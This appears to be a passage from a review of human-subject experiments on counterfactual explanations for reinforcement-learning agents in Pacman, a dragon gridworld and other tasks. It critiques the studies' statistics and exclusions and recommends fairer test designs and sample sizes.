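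To recognise a strategy, a viewer has to know how an object must change and what the agent does in response. In Pacman, an agent that hunts blue ghosts and one that avoids ordinary ghosts both react to ghosts, so seeing that the ghosts change isn't enough to tell the agents apart. The viewer also has to notice whether the agent turns towards the ghost or away from it. If a frame doesn't produce the target action, it can therefore lead the viewer to conclude the opposite of the truth, because the label above it gives an action that the agent wouldn't take there.

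### Telling three Pacman agents apart

Huber and colleagues tested people on this harder task, using their blue-ghost, power-pill and fear-ghosts agents. They recruited 90 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk and kept the data from 81. Everyone saw the same five frames per agent, labelled with the agent's actions. One group saw nothing else, a second also saw CSE's counterfactual states, and a third also saw GANterfactual-RL's.

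For each agent, participants chose up to two objects from a list of six that they thought mattered most to its strategy. They earned a point for choosing the object that the agent's reward made most important, provided they chose nothing else except Pacman, since every agent depends on his position. Choosing one object at random each time would earn 0.5 of the 3 points on average, and choosing two would earn 0.2.

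The group without counterfactual states averaged 0.80, the CSE group 1.18 and the GANterfactual-RL group 1.65. The GANterfactual-RL group scored significantly higher than both the group without counterfactual states (p = 0.001) and the CSE group (p = 0.038). Its score is 55% of the maximum, although the paper gives 50%. In similar earlier studies, people reached 37% with saliency maps and 60% with reward decomposition. Reward decomposition splits the agent's expected reward by source, but it requires an agent built for the purpose.

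Huber and colleagues write that CSE's states also helped, but the evidence for this is weaker. They had predicted that the states would mislead people, because so few of them change the agent's action, and they tested only for that effect (p = 0.953). A test for a difference in either direction would give a p-value of about 0.09, so the CSE group's higher score may be due to chance.

Uneven exclusions are a bigger problem. Huber and colleagues excluded people who rushed, wrote nonsense or never looked at a counterfactual state, though the last rule couldn't apply to the group that wasn't shown any. The GANterfactual-RL group lost seven of its 30 members, the CSE group lost two, and the group without counterfactual states lost nobody. If the seven had stayed, their group's score would have been 1.45 if they averaged 0.80, or 1.27 if they all scored 0. GANterfactual-RL probably helped, but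 the exclusions could account for almost half of its lead.

The participants then made five choices about which agent should play for them, either to score points or to survive. Neither kind of counterfactual state helped them choose better. Choosing well required knowing Pacman as well as the agents. The fear-ghosts agent survived by far the longest but averaged only 944 points, against 2,036 for the blue-ghost agent. Someone who understood that the fear-ghosts agent avoids ghosts could still have picked it to score points, because people often assume that whoever survives longest also scores most.

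Satisfaction didn't rise either. On a five-point scale, people without counterfactual states averaged 3.77 after the first task, and the CSE group averaged 3.20. Huber and colleagues tested whether the GANterfactual-RL group was *more* satisfied than people without counterfactual states and got p = 0.996. Testing for lower satisfaction instead would give a p-value of about 0.004, so these states apparently lowered satisfaction too, even though they improved understanding. Participants in both groups that saw counterfactual states complained about artefacts.

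### Predicting moves in the dragon game

Gajcin and Dusparic compared RACCER with GANterfactual-RL by asking people to predict an agent's actions. They recruited 153 people, of whom 121 passed the attention checks. For each of two agents, participants studied ten states from the dragon gridworld, each with two counterfactual states, and then predicted the agent's action in ten new states without explanations.

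The 63 people who saw RACCER's states predicted correctly 76.2% of the time, compared with 70.9% for the 58 who saw the GAN's (p = 0.0185, one-tailed). Over 20 predictions, that is about one more correct answer per person.

No group saw only the states and actions, so the experiment can't show that either method helped. Guessing among six actions would be right 17% of the time, but participants might reach 70% after seeing ten examples of an agent's play, without any counterfactual states.

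Gajcin and Dusparic also removed unrealistic states before the experiment. Only the GAN produces such states, so RACCER's lead over it might have been larger without this filtering. They don't mention removing states where the agent fails to choose the target action. If participants saw such states from the GAN, the states were mislabeled, and this could explain RACCER's lead just as well as reachability does.

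The two agents differed mainly in how they dealt with walls. One went around them to keep costs low, and the other chopped through them to finish sooner. When people were asked which agent to use for a low-cost game and which for a quick one, they chose correctly 53.2% of the time with RACCER and 58.6% with the GAN, compared with 50% for guessing. They could predict about three quarters of the agents' moves but could barely tell the agents apart. Much of their accuracy in predicting moves probably came from behaviour the agents share, such as shooting the dragon when nothing is in the way.

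Participants rated RACCER's states as more useful, detailed and complete than the GAN's. The difference in ratings for actionability wasn't significant (p = 0.07), although reachable states are supposed to give people something they can act on.

### Experiments from 2025 and 2026

The most favourable recent result comes from Singh and colleagues, whose reverse world model helped people work out why a coffee-making agent had failed. The images helped in all four scenarios, but not equally:

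| What had changed | Correct with generated images | Correct without |
|---|---:|---:|
| An essential object had moved | 86% | 33% |
| An essential object was missing | 84% | 42% |
| Something blocked an essential object | 62% | 27% |
| A non-essential object was missing | 27% | 3% |

People who saw the generated images also reported higher satisfaction, more trust and less mental effort, and took no longer to answer. In Pacman, satisfaction fell. The difference may be because Singh and colleagues' images showed the answer to the exact question participants faced. The higher trust isn't clearly a good result, since the agent went wrong in every scenario.

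An experiment by Towers and colleagues shows how hard it is to recognise an agent's strategy, though it didn't test counterfactual states. They trained four Ms Pacman agents, each with a different goal: to eat dots, to eat energy pills and ghosts, to survive, or to die quickly. They then asked 100 people to identify an agent's goal. People were right 53.0% of the time with a video of the agent's play from a similar moment in training, 34.9% with a forecast of its rewards, 28.7% with a sentence naming its next action, and 22.5% with a saliency map. Guessing would be right 25% of the time.

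A counterfactual state also explains only the agent's next action. Huber and colleagues' results suggest that people can still learn something about the agent's strategy from it, but their participants saw only still frames and might have learned as much from a few seconds of video.

However, showing people more of an agent's play doesn't always help them understand it. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories* (2022) showed participants how an agent continues playing from altered states. Participants then picked the correct description of the agent's behaviour 36.4% of the time, barely above the 33.3% expected from guessing.

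Evidence from outside games is also mixed. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) compared ordinary counterfactuals, which give a single alternative value, with ones that give a range of values. Only the ranges significantly improved understanding over no explanation. The equivalent in Pacman would be to show how far a ghost can move before the agent chooses a different action. STACHE's robustness regions do something close to this for small grids. The August 2026 comparison by Gajcin and colleagues had no participants, which they name as a limitation.

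### Highlights, charts and sliders

Part of the benefit may come from how Olson and colleagues presented the states. They showed each pair with the differences highlighted, and participants could click on the query state to play the three steps before it. After each example, participants said which pictures they had used. The most common answer was "mostly highlights" in the CSE group (34% of 600 answers) and both equally in the stored-frame group (39%). One participant who saw stored frames couldn't tell which picture a highlight belonged to.

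The chart may have mattered just as much. It turned 20 separate impressions into a count for each object, so a short bar for the ship stood out even if no single frame had been convincing. One participant had blamed the shields because of where the damage was, but dropped the idea after seeing in the chart how often they had ticked the shields. In trial runs, people who could go back through the individual examples had felt overwhelmed. But everyone in the final study saw both the highlights and the chart, so it is unknown how well the frames would have worked on their own.

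The tutorial may also have led people to read too much into the highlights. It described them as showing where the agent is looking for change, but some may only mark the generator's mistakes.

Huber and colleagues used a slider that gradually faded the query state into the counterfactual state. Moving the slider makes small changes easy to spot, but the pictures in between aren't game states. A ghost that has moved fades out in one place and appears in another, and the slider doesn't show at what point the agent's action would change. Participants had no highlights or chart, so their lower satisfaction could be due to the presentation as well as the artefacts.

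People's own ratings are a poor guide to which format works. All 60 participants in the Space Invaders study called the explanations useful, including those in the group that got worse. In Gajcin and Dusparic's test of ACTER, people preferred the full answers but did no better with them. Towers and colleagues found that people who felt very confident after reading the agent's next action identified its goal 21% of the time, which is below chance.

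### How to design a fair test

A task that tests people's understanding should match the purpose of the explanation, and people shouldn't be able to copy the answer from the explanation. *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Gyevnar and Towers, 2025) compares several tasks. Predicting the agent's next action is easy to score, but it can also be easy to guess and reveals little about whether people understand the agent's long-term aims. Identifying the agent's goal requires several agents trained with different rewards. Asking what change would make the agent act differently seems to suit counterfactual states, but people have usually just seen the answer in the explanation.

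Testing people on new edits would avoid that problem. After people have seen what happens when a ghost disappears from one corridor, a researcher could move a ghost into another corridor and ask them what the agent will do next, then run the agent to get the correct answer. When the task is to detect faulty agents, some pairs should contain two sound agents, to measure how often people see a flaw that isn't there.

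Gyevnar and Towers recommend always including a group without explanations. That group should see the same query states and actions as everyone else, and if people answer both before and after seeing explanations, it should answer twice too. Another group should spend the same length of time studying other information, such as extra frames or a short video. *CausalXRL* (2026) used a similar control in a strategy game, where the control group could look back at earlier states while the other group saw causal models of the agent's decisions.

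Another group could see counterfactual states generated for a different agent. If that group does just as well, the states are helping people learn about the game rather than the agent.

Different participants should see different query states, some of them chosen at random, so that the result doesn't depend on a few favorable examples. Researchers shouldn't remove bad states by hand. If an automatic check would reject invalid or illegal states in real use, the experiment should apply it to every method and leave those questions unanswered, as they would be for a real user. Rules for excluding participants should be the same for every group, and researchers should also report results for everyone originally assigned to each group.

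The number of participants depends on the smallest benefit worth detecting. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two groups at the usual 5% level, each group needs roughly

$$n \approx \frac{16}{d^2}$$

people, where *d* is the difference in average scores divided by the standard deviation. Huber and colleagues planned for a *d* of 0.7, which takes about 33 people per group, or the 28 they aimed for with a one-tailed test. RACCER's lead over the GAN corresponds to a *d* of about 0.4, judging by its p-value, and detecting that reliably takes about 100 per group. If the outcome is simply right or wrong, telling 70% from 50% takes just over 90 per group.

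Asking each person more questions also helps, but it can't replace recruiting more people, because one person's answers tend to resemble each other. Singh and colleagues' overall test treats 280 answers from 70 people as independent, which makes the result look more certain than it is. Towers and colleagues asked only four questions per explanation. In hindsight, they would ask ten or twelve questions about fewer explanations, so that one mistake matters less.
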